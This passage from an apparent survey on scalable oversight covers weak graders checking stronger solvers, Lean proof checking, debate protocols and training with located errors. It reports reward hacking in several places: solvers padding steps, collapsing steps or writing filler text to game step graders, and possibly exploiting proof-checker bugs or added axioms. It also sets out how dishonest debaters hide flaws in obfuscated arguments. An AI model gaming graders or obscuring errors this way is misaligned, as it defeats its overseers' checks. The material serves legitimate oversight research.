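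Runs of the same model are not independent, though, because they tend to miss the same errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* describes this with a correlation, ρ, between two verdicts on the same flawed solution. If α is the chance that the grader accepts a given flawed solution and ᾱ is its average over all flawed solutions, then

ρ = Var(α) / [ᾱ(1 − ᾱ)]

A value of 0 means that the runs are independent, and 1 means that they always agree. If α follows a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, the share of flawed solutions that survive k runs is

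m_k = [a/(a + b)] × [(a + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)]

where a/(a + b) = ᾱ and 1/(a + b + 1) = ρ. The last column below applies this to the same grader with a correlation of 0.3, for sound solutions as well as flawed ones. The bottom row assumes that half of all solutions are flawed.

| | One run | Eight independent runs | Eight runs, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions rejected | 40% | 98% | 83% |
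| Sound solutions rejected | 10% | 57% | 33% |
| Share of accepted solutions that are flawed | 40% | 4% | 20% |

When the runs are correlated, about 17% of flawed solutions get through, compared with 2% if the runs were independent. Correlated runs also reject fewer sound solutions, because their false alarms fall repeatedly on the same ones. But an overseer who assumed the runs were independent would expect one in 25 accepted solutions to be flawed, when the real figure is one in five.

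Later runs help less because the flawed solutions that survive the early ones are mostly those the grader nearly always accepts. More runs can even lower the share of accepted solutions that are sound. In one simulated case, where a grader accepts 67% of sound solutions and 30% of flawed ones on average, that share rises from 69% after one run to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after twenty. It falls because sound solutions that the grader almost always accepts are rarer in this case than flawed ones that it almost always accepts, so repeated runs eventually remove sound solutions faster.

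The analysis uses only simulated data, but an overseer could estimate ρ for a real grader by having it judge each of a sample of the solver's own errors twice. The First Proof results suggest that errors missed by several runs at once matter on hard proofs. Extra runs barely raised GPT-5.5's recall when it read the proofs directly, and raised it only from 66% to 71% when it used modules. The module runs all used the same translation, which would have made their misses more alike.

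The cascade analysis recommends changing the model family or the source of evidence instead of adding runs. Changing the family may not be enough, since the paper also cites a study in which nine frontier judges from seven families together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. A check that works differently, such as running a program, is more likely to catch errors that the models all miss.

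### Comparing the work with a correct solution

With a reference solution, the grader doesn't have to solve the problem, but it still has to compare two solutions that may use different approaches. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested how much a reference helps models find the first wrong step. The test used 1,002 flawed student attempts at grade-school problems and 2,077 flawed solutions to competition problems from Lightman and colleagues' data.

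In one grade-school problem about the number of kitchens in a space station, the reference solution takes three steps and the student's takes six. The student introduces an unknown x that the reference never uses, and the two solutions share no intermediate value until the student's fourth step. Comparing them line by line would not reveal where the student went wrong.

The researchers therefore added an intermediate stage. They gave the model the reference and asked it to correct the student's solution while keeping the student's method and changing as little as possible. The model then compared the original with the corrected copy. The table gives the share of first errors that four of the six models located.

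| Model | Grade school: no reference | Reference | Corrected copy | Competition: no reference | Reference | Corrected copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 42.5% | 49.5% | 61.3% | 19.6% | 24.1% | 33.0% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

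With the corrected copy, Llama3-70B almost caught up with GPT-4o on grade-school problems. But on competition problems, even the best of the six models located only about half of the errors when given a correct solution. Every solution in the test was flawed, so the test didn't measure how often the models would reject correct ones.

Qwen2.5-72B-Math did worse with help, although it is good at solving these problems. It often left the student's error in the corrected copy and then made up a later step to force the answer to match the reference. Comparing such a copy with the student's solution doesn't reveal the original error. In a manual check, only about 70% of its corrected copies were correct, compared with over 93% for most of the other models.

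Of the features Srivatsa and colleagues analysed, the best predictor of success was how closely the reference or corrected copy matched the student's work up to the error. Whether the model could solve the problem mattered very little. Models also tended to place misunderstandings of the question much later than they occurred.

An overseer of a stronger solver would usually have no reference solution. Srivatsa and colleagues note that in earlier work, where models wrote corrected solutions without a reference, success depended on whether the model could solve the problem. A weak overseer could still use reference solutions to audit a solver on problems people have solved, and then judge how far to trust it on others.

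### Choosing and training solvers for legibility

A stronger model can also be trained to write solutions that a weaker model can follow and check. In prover-verifier games, which researchers applied to language models in 2024, the stronger model is the prover and the weaker one is the verifier. The verifier learns to reject wrong solutions, including those from a prover trained to mislead it. Without this training, the prover could earn its reward just by sounding convincing.

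Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured how legible existing models' reasoning is to weaker models without special training. They collected about 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. They cut each trace off at various points and asked one of two small models, Phi-3-Mini or Llama-3.2-1B, to continue it to an answer. A model's "transfer utility" is the small models' average accuracy when continuing its traces, across all cut-off points, on problems that all 12 models had answered correctly.

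Across all 12 solvers, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.35, which could easily be chance with so few models. The most accurate solver, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked near the bottom on transfer utility, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate after the two GPT-OSS models, ranked first and third. Longer traces were generally easier to continue (correlation 0.68), so transfer utility partly measures how much of the work the solver wrote down.

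An overseer may be able to choose a more legible solver without giving up accuracy. Kimi-K2-Thinking answered 70% of questions correctly and ranked first on transfer utility, while a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 68% correctly but ranked eleventh.

Roytburg and colleagues then asked Phi-3-Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, to judge whether the solvers' traces were correct. This tests a weak grader directly, but only on detecting incorrect traces, not on locating the first wrong step. On mathematics, Phi-3-Mini was more accurate on traces from solvers with higher transfer utility. The correlation between transfer utility and its F1 score for finding incorrect traces was 0.85 with inserted errors and 0.81 with natural ones. After adjusting for length, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.58.

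Phi-3-Mini's F1 on natural errors in mathematics varied widely by solver. It was 0.80 with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 0.85 with DeepSeek-R1, but only 0.47 with GPT-OSS-120B. Phi-3-Mini scored 0.83 on inserted errors in GPT-OSS-120B's traces, so a test with inserted errors would have missed most of this weakness. But the solvers did not all fail on the same problems, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

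Legibility did not help on the science questions, where Phi-3-Mini's average F1 was below 0.3. A clear trace can help a small model follow a calculation, but it does not help the model judge whether a claim about chemistry is true.

Common training signals may not encourage legibility either. The scores that the trained step grader Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave to traces were almost unrelated to their transfer utility. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training solvers to write directly in modules. The weak grader would then at least not have to translate the reasoning into modules, and the solver would have to state exactly what each part of its argument assumes.

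### Letting a program check the proof

A checker can verify a formal proof without understanding the mathematics. A proof assistant such as Lean has a small central program, the kernel, that checks each inference against its rules. The kernel rejects an invalid step however capable the solver is and however plausible the step looks.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported the same day that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that Lean's kernel accepted them. Another kernel, written independently in a different programming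 language, accepted the full proof in less than half an hour.

Using several kernels guards against a bug in any one of them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean had such a bug earlier in the year, and a model trained to get proofs accepted might learn to exploit one. Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without this check, a solver could "prove" anything by assuming it as an axiom.

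A person or model still has to write the formal proof, which is much harder than checking it. In *ProofGap*, Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder it is to write a whole proof than to prove a single step. They converted the steps of textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis into 26,116 formal statements. For each statement, a model has to prove the next claim in Lean, given the facts established earlier in the solution.

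Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol each proved 87.9% of a sample of 280 steps within eight attempts. They proved only 13.9% and 21.4%, respectively, of the complete exercises the steps came from. Three specialised provers with 7 or 8 billion parameters proved 36% to 40% of the steps and 4% to 7% of the exercises.

One way to locate a first error is to check each step in turn, taking the earlier ones as premises. But failing to prove a step is only weak evidence that it is wrong. Every step in ProofGap is valid, and even the best models failed to prove about one in eight. An exercise has 8.7 steps on average, so a grader that rejected any step it couldn't prove would pass only about a third of sound solutions if its failures were independent. Xie and colleagues did not test whether models can identify invalid steps.

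A weaker overseer would do better to make the solver supply the formal proof, as Alpöge and Claude did. The overseer then only needs to run the kernel, and the solver has to deal with any step it cannot formalise. This can make a difference in practice. Among OpenAI's October manuscripts, the three that the company withdrew over a sign error all lacked Lean code.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

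A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what people meant. For the Riemann hypothesis, the meaning was fairly easy to settle because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal version for Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, before the proof existed. Experts had examined that version, and nobody had written it to suit the proof.

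Volunteers copied that statement into a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People therefore had to understand only a short statement and the definitions it uses, while programs checked the 17 million lines.

The Xena blogger estimates that the Lean code for about 38 of 290 results in OpenAI's manuscripts does not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage of the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon. One of those papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. The code is still valid, and OpenAI never said that it covered the main result. But a reader who saw only that the code compiled could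 easily think it covered the main result.

In software, the formal statement is a specification of what the program should do, and usually nobody has written one in advance. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real bug reports and feature requests. One report is about a histogram whose axis does not stretch to fit the whole plot. Its specification requires a box that contains every point and touches at least one point on each side. Without the requirement to touch points, a box a hundred times too large would satisfy the specification.

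Without a specification, Claude Opus 4.8 produced code that passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the tasks. An automated audit then looked for inputs on which its code behaved differently from the official fix. Only 58.2% of the tasks also passed the audit, so nearly a third of the solutions that had passed the tests failed it.

When Opus 4.8 received the researchers' formal specification, it passed the tests on 94% to 96% of the tasks, depending on the verification system. Almost all of these solutions came with a proof that satisfied the specification. The proof applies to a version of the code written in the verifier's language, and it depends on assumptions about the existing functions the code calls. Model judges had to confirm that this version matched the actual change.

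When Opus 4.8 had to write its own specification, it did no better on the tests than without one. In a separate test of specification writing, only 56% of its specifications passed an audit by other model graders. The specifications were rarely too loose about the functions they described, and their most common fault, in about 42% of cases, was leaving out part of the behaviour the task required. A weak overseer has the same difficulty finding such an omission as a grader has finding a missing case in a proof, because none of the lines that are there is wrong.

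## Correcting and training a stronger model with located errors

When an overseer finds the first wrong step in a solution, the solver can keep the sound steps before it and try again from there. Developers can also use the error's location in training to encourage the sound steps and discourage the wrong one. Both uses can work even when some locations are wrong, but most of the experiments depend on known answers.

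### Repairing a solution from its first error

In 2023, Tyen and colleagues tested whether a model could repair mistakes that it was bad at finding. They used PaLM 2's solutions from BIG-Bench Mistake. PaLM 2 gave the right location for fewer than a quarter of these solutions, so the researchers supplied the correct locations from the labels. PaLM 2 kept the steps before the mistake, had up to eight tries to replace the wrong step with a different one, and then continued to a new answer. For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure from randomly chosen steps.

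| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers lost, true location | Right answers lost, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

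When given the true location of the error, PaLM 2 fixed 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers as when given a random location. A few solutions had reached the right answer through a flawed step, and rewriting that step made some of those answers wrong.

These losses matter more when the solver is usually right. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers fixed and b the share of right answers lost. Then

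new accuracy = a × (1 − b) + (1 − a) × f

With the object-tracking figures, correction would raise a solver's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but would lower the accuracy of a solver that starts at 99% to 92.8%. The break-even point is a starting accuracy of about 87%. This calculation probably overstates the danger for a very accurate solver, since fewer of its right answers would contain a flawed step. The 6.7% loss of right answers is also based on only three solutions out of 45.

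### How accurate the location must be

Tyen and colleagues also simulated graders that gave the error's true location some of the time and a wrong one otherwise. On most tasks, once the grader was right about 60% to 70% of the time, the share of wrong answers fixed exceeded the share of right answers lost. Comparing the two shares directly gives them equal weight, which is appropriate for a solver that is right about half the time. A more accurate solver has more right answers to lose, so it would need a more accurate grader.

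The researchers then tested a weak grader directly by training a much smaller version of PaLM 2 to find the larger one's mistakes. They trained it on four of the tasks at a time and tested it on the fifth. It did better on four of the five tasks than the larger model did when prompted with three examples, but its best score was 37.7%, well short of the required accuracy. OpenAI's o3 has since roughly reached the required accuracy, but it is far stronger than the solver whose mistakes it was finding.

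The location does not have to be exact, but restarting too late is worse than restarting too early, because a late restart keeps the error while an early one only rewrites some sound steps. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters locate the first errors in their own wrong solutions. Restarts at or before the first error led to a right answer two to four times as often as restarts after it.

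When the models wrote their solutions one separate step at a time, 60% to 80% of their restarts came at or before the first error, compared with 30% to 45% when they wrote continuous text. These percentages are approximate because three frontier models supplied the reference locations for the first errors, and all three agreed on only 51% of the step-by-step solutions.

In those tests, the researchers told the models which solutions were wrong. When the models had to judge that themselves, repair did more harm than good. A single check flagged 68% of the wrong solutions but also 33% of the right ones, and the repairs fixed 6.2% of wrong answers while spoiling 10.9% of right ones. Repairing a solution only when all nine checks found a fault reduced the spoiled answers to 6.0%, but it reduced the fixed ones to 3.5%. The researchers achieved a net gain by restoring the original answer whenever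 the procedure ended without a solution the model accepted. A weak overseer that raises many false alarms could likewise make a good solver worse, even if it locates real errors well.

### Problems that a restart does not solve

Restarting helps only if the solver can find a better way forward. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *InT* on 334 hard competition problems that a 4-billion-parameter solver had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. The solver compared one of its failed attempts with a reference solution, identified the first error and wrote a replacement step. It then made 32 new attempts from each of several starting points.

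| Starting point | Problems solved at least once (of 334) |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 |
| The steps before the error | 31 |
| The steps up to and including the error | 29 |
| The steps before the error and a replacement written without a reference solution | 47 |
| The steps before the error and a replacement written with a reference solution | 80 |
| The same, with a 30-billion-parameter model writing the replacement | 101 |

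Going back to the step before the error was no better than starting over. Some of the locations were probably wrong, since Srivatsa and colleagues found that models often misplace the first error even with a reference solution. But replacement steps at the same locations doubled the number of problems solved. An idea for the next step seems to have helped the solver more than the error's location did. Most of the gain disappeared without the reference solution, so a weak overseer that could find the error but not suggest a better step would help little on such problems.

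*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. Of 30 problems from a 2025 competition, eight were ones that a model had failed in 32 attempts but solved at least once when it continued from the sound opening steps of a failed attempt. However, the model made 32 new attempts from each opening, or up to 1,024 per problem, and it might have solved some of the eight with that many attempts from scratch.

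### Learning from restarts

Reinforcement learning trains a solver by making rewarded attempts more likely. In a common version called GRPO, the reward depends only on the final answer, and every step in an attempt gets the same credit. If a solver writes nine sound steps and then makes a mistake that leads to a wrong answer, training discourages all ten steps. Working out how much each step contributed to the result is called the credit assignment problem.

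Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, address it by restarting from the first error during training:

1. The solver attempts a problem until it produces a wrong answer.
2. It reads that attempt, knowing that the answer is wrong, and names the first wrong step.
3. It goes back to just before that step and writes four new continuations.
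4. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
5. Training makes the successful continuations more likely and the failed ones less likely, without adjusting the earlier steps they share.

All four continuations have the same opening, so any difference in their results must come from what follows. If r_i is the reward for continuation i, its training signal is

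A_i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of the four continuations succeeds, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful continuation gets a signal of about +1.7 and the others get about −0.6 each. If all four fail, every signal is zero and the solver learns nothing from them, so the method also uses four ordinary attempts at each problem.

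The paper proves that knowing where to restart can, in principle, greatly reduce the number of samples a solver needs. Suppose that only a share p of the possible restart points offer a substantially better next step. To guarantee an improvement, random restarts need about 1/p² times as many samples as restarts from those points alone, or 25 times as many if p is 20%. The proof assumes a perfect way of recognising those points.

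The solvers' own error locations were often inaccurate. The researchers compared the steps chosen by OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with those chosen by Claude Opus 4.5 on programming problems, where an attempt averaged about 17 steps. About half of OLMo's locations were at or before Opus's, and the rest were later. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases where OLMo's location was at or before Opus's, and in 16.3% of cases where it was later.

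Naming a step at or before the right one is an easy standard, because a model that always named step 1 would meet it every time. OLMo also gave 98% of its answers as a number with no written reasoning, so a version that examined the steps first might do better.

The researchers trained OLMo and Qwen2.5-14B on 400 Olympiad problems and tested them on ten question sets. Restarting at the located error gave the best result on six of the ten sets for OLMo and seven for Qwen. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on some of these sets, averaged over three training runs.

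| Solver and subject | Before training | Final answers only (GRPO) | Random restarts | Restarts at the located error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, Olympiad problems | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.7 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, common sense | 65.8 | 66.1 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, physics | 26.6 | 26.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B, common sense | 72.2 | 72.3 | 56.9 | 74.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B, physics | 45.4 | 42.3 | 33.9 | 54.5 |

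Qwen did not improve on new Olympiad problems, the kind it had trained on. Its large gains were in other subjects, and random restarts produced most of them. Gains like these after training on mathematics may partly reflect something simpler than better reasoning, such as giving answers in the required form. OLMo's results are stronger evidence that locating the error helps, because OLMo got worse with random restarts and better with restarts at the located error. But the runs varied widely, and OLMo's common-sense score with random restarts had a standard deviation of 26 points.

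On programming problems, OLMo reached the same pass rates two to three times faster with located restarts than with GRPO, although each training update took about 1.5 times as long on average. The researchers trained and tested the model on the same problems, but held back some of the test cases for each.

A weaker model could take over naming the step. Its mistakes would do limited damage, because the final answers still determine the rewards and naming the wrong step mostly wastes attempts. But this protection requires known answers or automatic tests, which the researchers list as a limitation of the method.

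### Weak critics and stronger solvers

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) used a weaker model to help a stronger one in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. The solver, Qwen3-8B, answered 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Qwen3-1.7B wrote a critique of each answer, and the solver then revised its answer using the critique. Working alone, the critic got 40% of the problems right in one attempt and the solver got 71.67%, a gap of about 32 points. After revising, the solver got 75.00% right.

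That is an increase from 43 problems to 45, which could easily be due to chance. When the solver had two or four attempts at each problem and any correct attempt counted as solving it, it did equally well with and without critiques.

The researchers also did not test whether the solver would have improved by revising its answers without a critique. It wrote each answer twice in the critique condition and only once in the baseline, so the chance to revise might alone explain the gain.

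Another of their experiments suggests that revision alone can help a great deal. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, worked on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, with critiques from a 3.8-billion-parameter model. Given 16 attempts per prompt, it met the instructions at least once on 77.8% of prompts without critiques and 90.8% with them. The researchers then looked for critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and, where possible, used one of these for all 16 revisions of a prompt. Phi-4 still reached 88.0%, keeping about four-fifths of the gain.

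The content of the critiques seems to have mattered more on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With 16 attempts, Phi-4 scored 83.8% without critiques, 90.4% with a new critique for each answer, and 83.3% with the harmful ones. With a single attempt, the critiques raised its score by only 1.5 points.

General advice was enough to produce these gains, even without the exact location of an error. A critique might be only a note that a condition was missing or that a boundary case needed checking. On GPQA Diamond, Phi-4 scored 87.4% when it used one randomly chosen critique for all 16 of its answers to a question. The critic had written it about one answer, so the critique could locate the errors in the other 15 only if they shared the same mistake. Phi-4 reached 92.4% with a critique chosen because it had turned a wrong answer into a right one, but an overseer without the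 correct answers could not make that choice.

The researchers' training method relies on correct answers too. It keeps a critique only if the revised answer is right and the critique passes a check for relevance and usefulness. The solver then learns to assign each next word the same probability without the critique as it does with it.

With Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the critic, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on 121 science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell back to 39.3% by the end of training. The researchers picked the peak using the same questions on which they report the result, which favours the method. Phi-4 kept more of its gain on IFEval, where its score rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. Neither experiment had a control where the solver learned from its own successful revisions without critiques, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the weak critic.

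### Step scores as training rewards

Developers can also use a step grader's scores as rewards to train the stronger model, instead of repairing one solution at a time. Lightman and colleagues found in 2023 that a process reward model (PRM) trained on step labels was better at choosing among finished solutions than a grader trained on final results. They didn't test the PRM's scores as training rewards, however, and a grader that chooses well may still be a poor training target.

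Some later work has found that step graders help in training. *ScalePRM* reports training a 7-billion-parameter solver with a 14-billion-parameter critic, which checked each step and then gave a verdict on the whole solution. With that verdict as the reward, the solver averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% when the reward depended on matching the known answer. This was not oversight by a weaker model, though, because the critic was larger than the solver and had learned from the judgements of a 32-billion-parameter model.

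Liu and colleagues compared two ways of adding a step grader to training on problems with known answers. One method adds the average step score to the reward for the final answer. Their own method uses the grader only to find the first error in solutions with wrong answers, then rewards the steps before it. The grader was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and the first step scoring below 0.8 counted as the error. The table gives each solver's average accuracy on eight tests.

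| Solver | Known answers only | With average step scores | With first-error location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

Adding the average scores made all three solvers worse, while using only the location of the first error improved them by 1.4 to 1.9 points. Liu and colleagues argue that a raw score is hard to interpret, whereas the location has a definite right answer that developers can test a grader against. Their solvers were about the same size as the grader, so the comparison does not show how a much stronger solver would respond.

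### How solvers exploit a step grader

Reinforcement learning favours whatever raises the reward, including mistakes that the grader misses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a solver rewarded for plausible steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. This would be a particular problem for a weak overseer, because training could steer a strong solver towards the errors the overseer is worst at catching. A catch rate measured before training would then overstate the share of errors the overseer catches afterwards.

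Some exploits have little to do with reasoning. Liu and colleagues used a solver that labelled its own steps, and at first they rewarded every step before the first error. The solver learned to split its work into many small steps, which put more of the text before the error and so earned more reward. The researchers reduced this by not rewarding the last part of the text before the error.

Adding up step scores can create a similar incentive. Suppose a sound solution has three steps that score 0.9 each, and a flawed one has the same three scores followed by a 0.1. The flawed solution has the higher total, 2.8 against 2.7. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) identifies this kind of summing as a main cause of exploitation. Taking the lowest score instead gives the flawed solution 0.1 and the sound one 0.9, so extra steps can't make up for a bad one.

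*Stop Summation* (2025), which proposed using the minimum, documents other exploits. One way of calculating the training signal penalised solutions with more steps, and the solver eventually put everything into a single step, leaving the grader no separate steps to check. In another case, the solver stopped attempting the problem and wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing.

The researchers tried to fix this by adding rewards for matching known answers, but this did not always work. When they doubled the weight of the step scores in one such run, training still collapsed after 365 updates and accuracy fell sharply. They could see the drop because they had the correct answers. An overseer with only the grader's scores could miss a decline in accuracy while the scores stayed high.

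## Oversight schemes that come down to checking one step

In the tests so far, a weak grader had to search a stronger solver's work for the error. An overseer could instead leave the search to a second strong model and judge only the step on which that model and the solver disagree. This works if the second model can find the error and the overseer can judge that step.

### Binary search between two provers

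Cryptographers developed the idea for ordinary computer programs. Suppose a client with a slow computer has two servers run a long program, and they return different answers. The client could settle the dispute by running the program itself, but it used the servers to avoid doing that. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a method that takes the client less computation, called refereed delegation, in which the client acts as the referee and finds the right answer as long as at least one server is honest.

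Both servers start the program in the same state and finish in different ones, so there must be a step that they enter in agreement and leave in disagreement. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, explain how a binary search finds it. With a program of 1,000 steps, it goes as follows:

1. The referee asks both servers for the program's state after step 500, meaning everything in its memory. To save space, each server sends a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice fits only one state.
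2. If the fingerprints match, the search moves to the second 500 steps. If they differ, it moves to the first 500.
3. The referee asks for the state halfway through the remaining steps, and repeats. The range shrinks to 500 steps, then 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.
4. After 10 rounds, one step remains. The referee runs that step and rejects any server whose result is wrong.

A program of a million steps would take 20 rounds. The referee chooses the next half by comparing two fingerprints, so it never has to look for a mistake. A grader that searches an agent's log by halves has a much harder job, since it must judge each time which half contains the error.

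The method depends on three conditions. First, two honest servers must compute exactly the same intermediate states, so that their fingerprints always match. Their results can differ because computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add numbers in different orders. Arun and colleagues, who apply the method to training and running neural networks, wrote software that fixes the order, which made a small Llama model about 60% slower on one type of chip.

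Second, at least one server must be honest. If both cheat, the referee will expose one of them and accept the other's wrong answer. Third, the referee must be able to carry out the disputed step. In Verde, this step is a single operation in the network and takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the whole model.

The method is practical where these conditions hold. *Refereed Learning* (2025) mentions that a company uses one of the protocols from *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the fuller version of the work. Written reasoning rarely meets the first condition, because two models can solve the same problem by different routes, which leaves no shared step 500 to compare.

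### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a related scheme for questions in ordinary language. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which model gave more true and useful information. Only one can win, so training rewards each model for exposing the other's mistakes.

One of their examples, counting prime numbers, works much like the binary search. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Asked how many are in each half, she answers 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice then splits that range the same way, and Bob again picks the half with the false count. Eventually she has to defend a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and rules against her, having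 checked some additions and one number without counting the primes.

Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes an enormous amount of time. They also ran a small experiment with a weak image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

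The judge's share of the work can be tiny. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a calculation made up of s simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob either accepts her work or points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge needs to read at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits, which cover the gate's position, its output and its two inputs. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

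Bob has to locate an error, but his task is slightly easier than the one in ProcessBench because he can refute Alice with any gate whose value contradicts its inputs, not just the first. But the proof assumes that both debaters are all-powerful, so Bob always finds a faulty gate if there is one. Irving and colleagues based their hopes for debate on a similar claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that only experiments could show where it holds.

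### Flaws that neither side can locate

The claim failed in experiments with human debaters and judges. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe physics debates in which the dishonest side could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

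An honest debater can know that an argument contains a false step without being able to tell which step it is. One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors without revealing what they are. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has none, and supports this with two statements: there is no prime factor below some number X, and there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one statement is false. To say reliably which one, the debater would have to be able to factor the number, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

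Binary search requires someone to say in each round which half contains the error, so it doesn't help when nobody knows where the error is. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks a single step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. The judge would need 500 checks for a 50% chance, compared with 10 rounds in refereed delegation.

Barnes and Christiano describe a general way to construct such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and supports their answer, then defends it in the same way with another claim. After many rounds, the debater has either reached a true claim or collected enough false ones to make their case easily.

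The judge can't reject an argument just because the other side says it contains an error somewhere, since a dishonest debater can say this about a sound argument too. Sound arguments can also be long, with many steps that must all be right. A spot check will rarely distinguish a sound argument from an obfuscated one, because almost all the steps in an obfuscated argument are correct. It would help if the judge knew that a capable critic would have found any real flaw, but Barnes and Christiano point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

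A strong debater may also reach the right answer for reasons it can't easily explain to the judge. Similarly, a human expert can recognise a wrong conclusion from experience but struggle to find the mistake in a long argument written for laypeople. So a second strong model can help a weak overseer with the errors it can locate, but it may only be able to warn that other errors exist.

### Prover-estimator debate

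One response is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols of this kind that an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument can be too long to produce even when the model's own reasoning is short.

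In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the critic no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a claim she thinks Bob misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach a statement that a person can judge. If Alice named the right direction, her reward is larger the further off Bob was.

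Suppose Alice makes 10 claims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the error in the same way in the next round, his estimate will be off by about 1 point. She therefore gains almost nothing from an error she can't locate.

If Alice is honest and Bob wrongly gives her claims low probabilities, she can keep choosing the claim where his estimate is furthest off. Either his estimates in one round will contradict those in the next, or the human judge will show that he was wrong. The rewards grow each round so that this late win outweighs her earlier losses.

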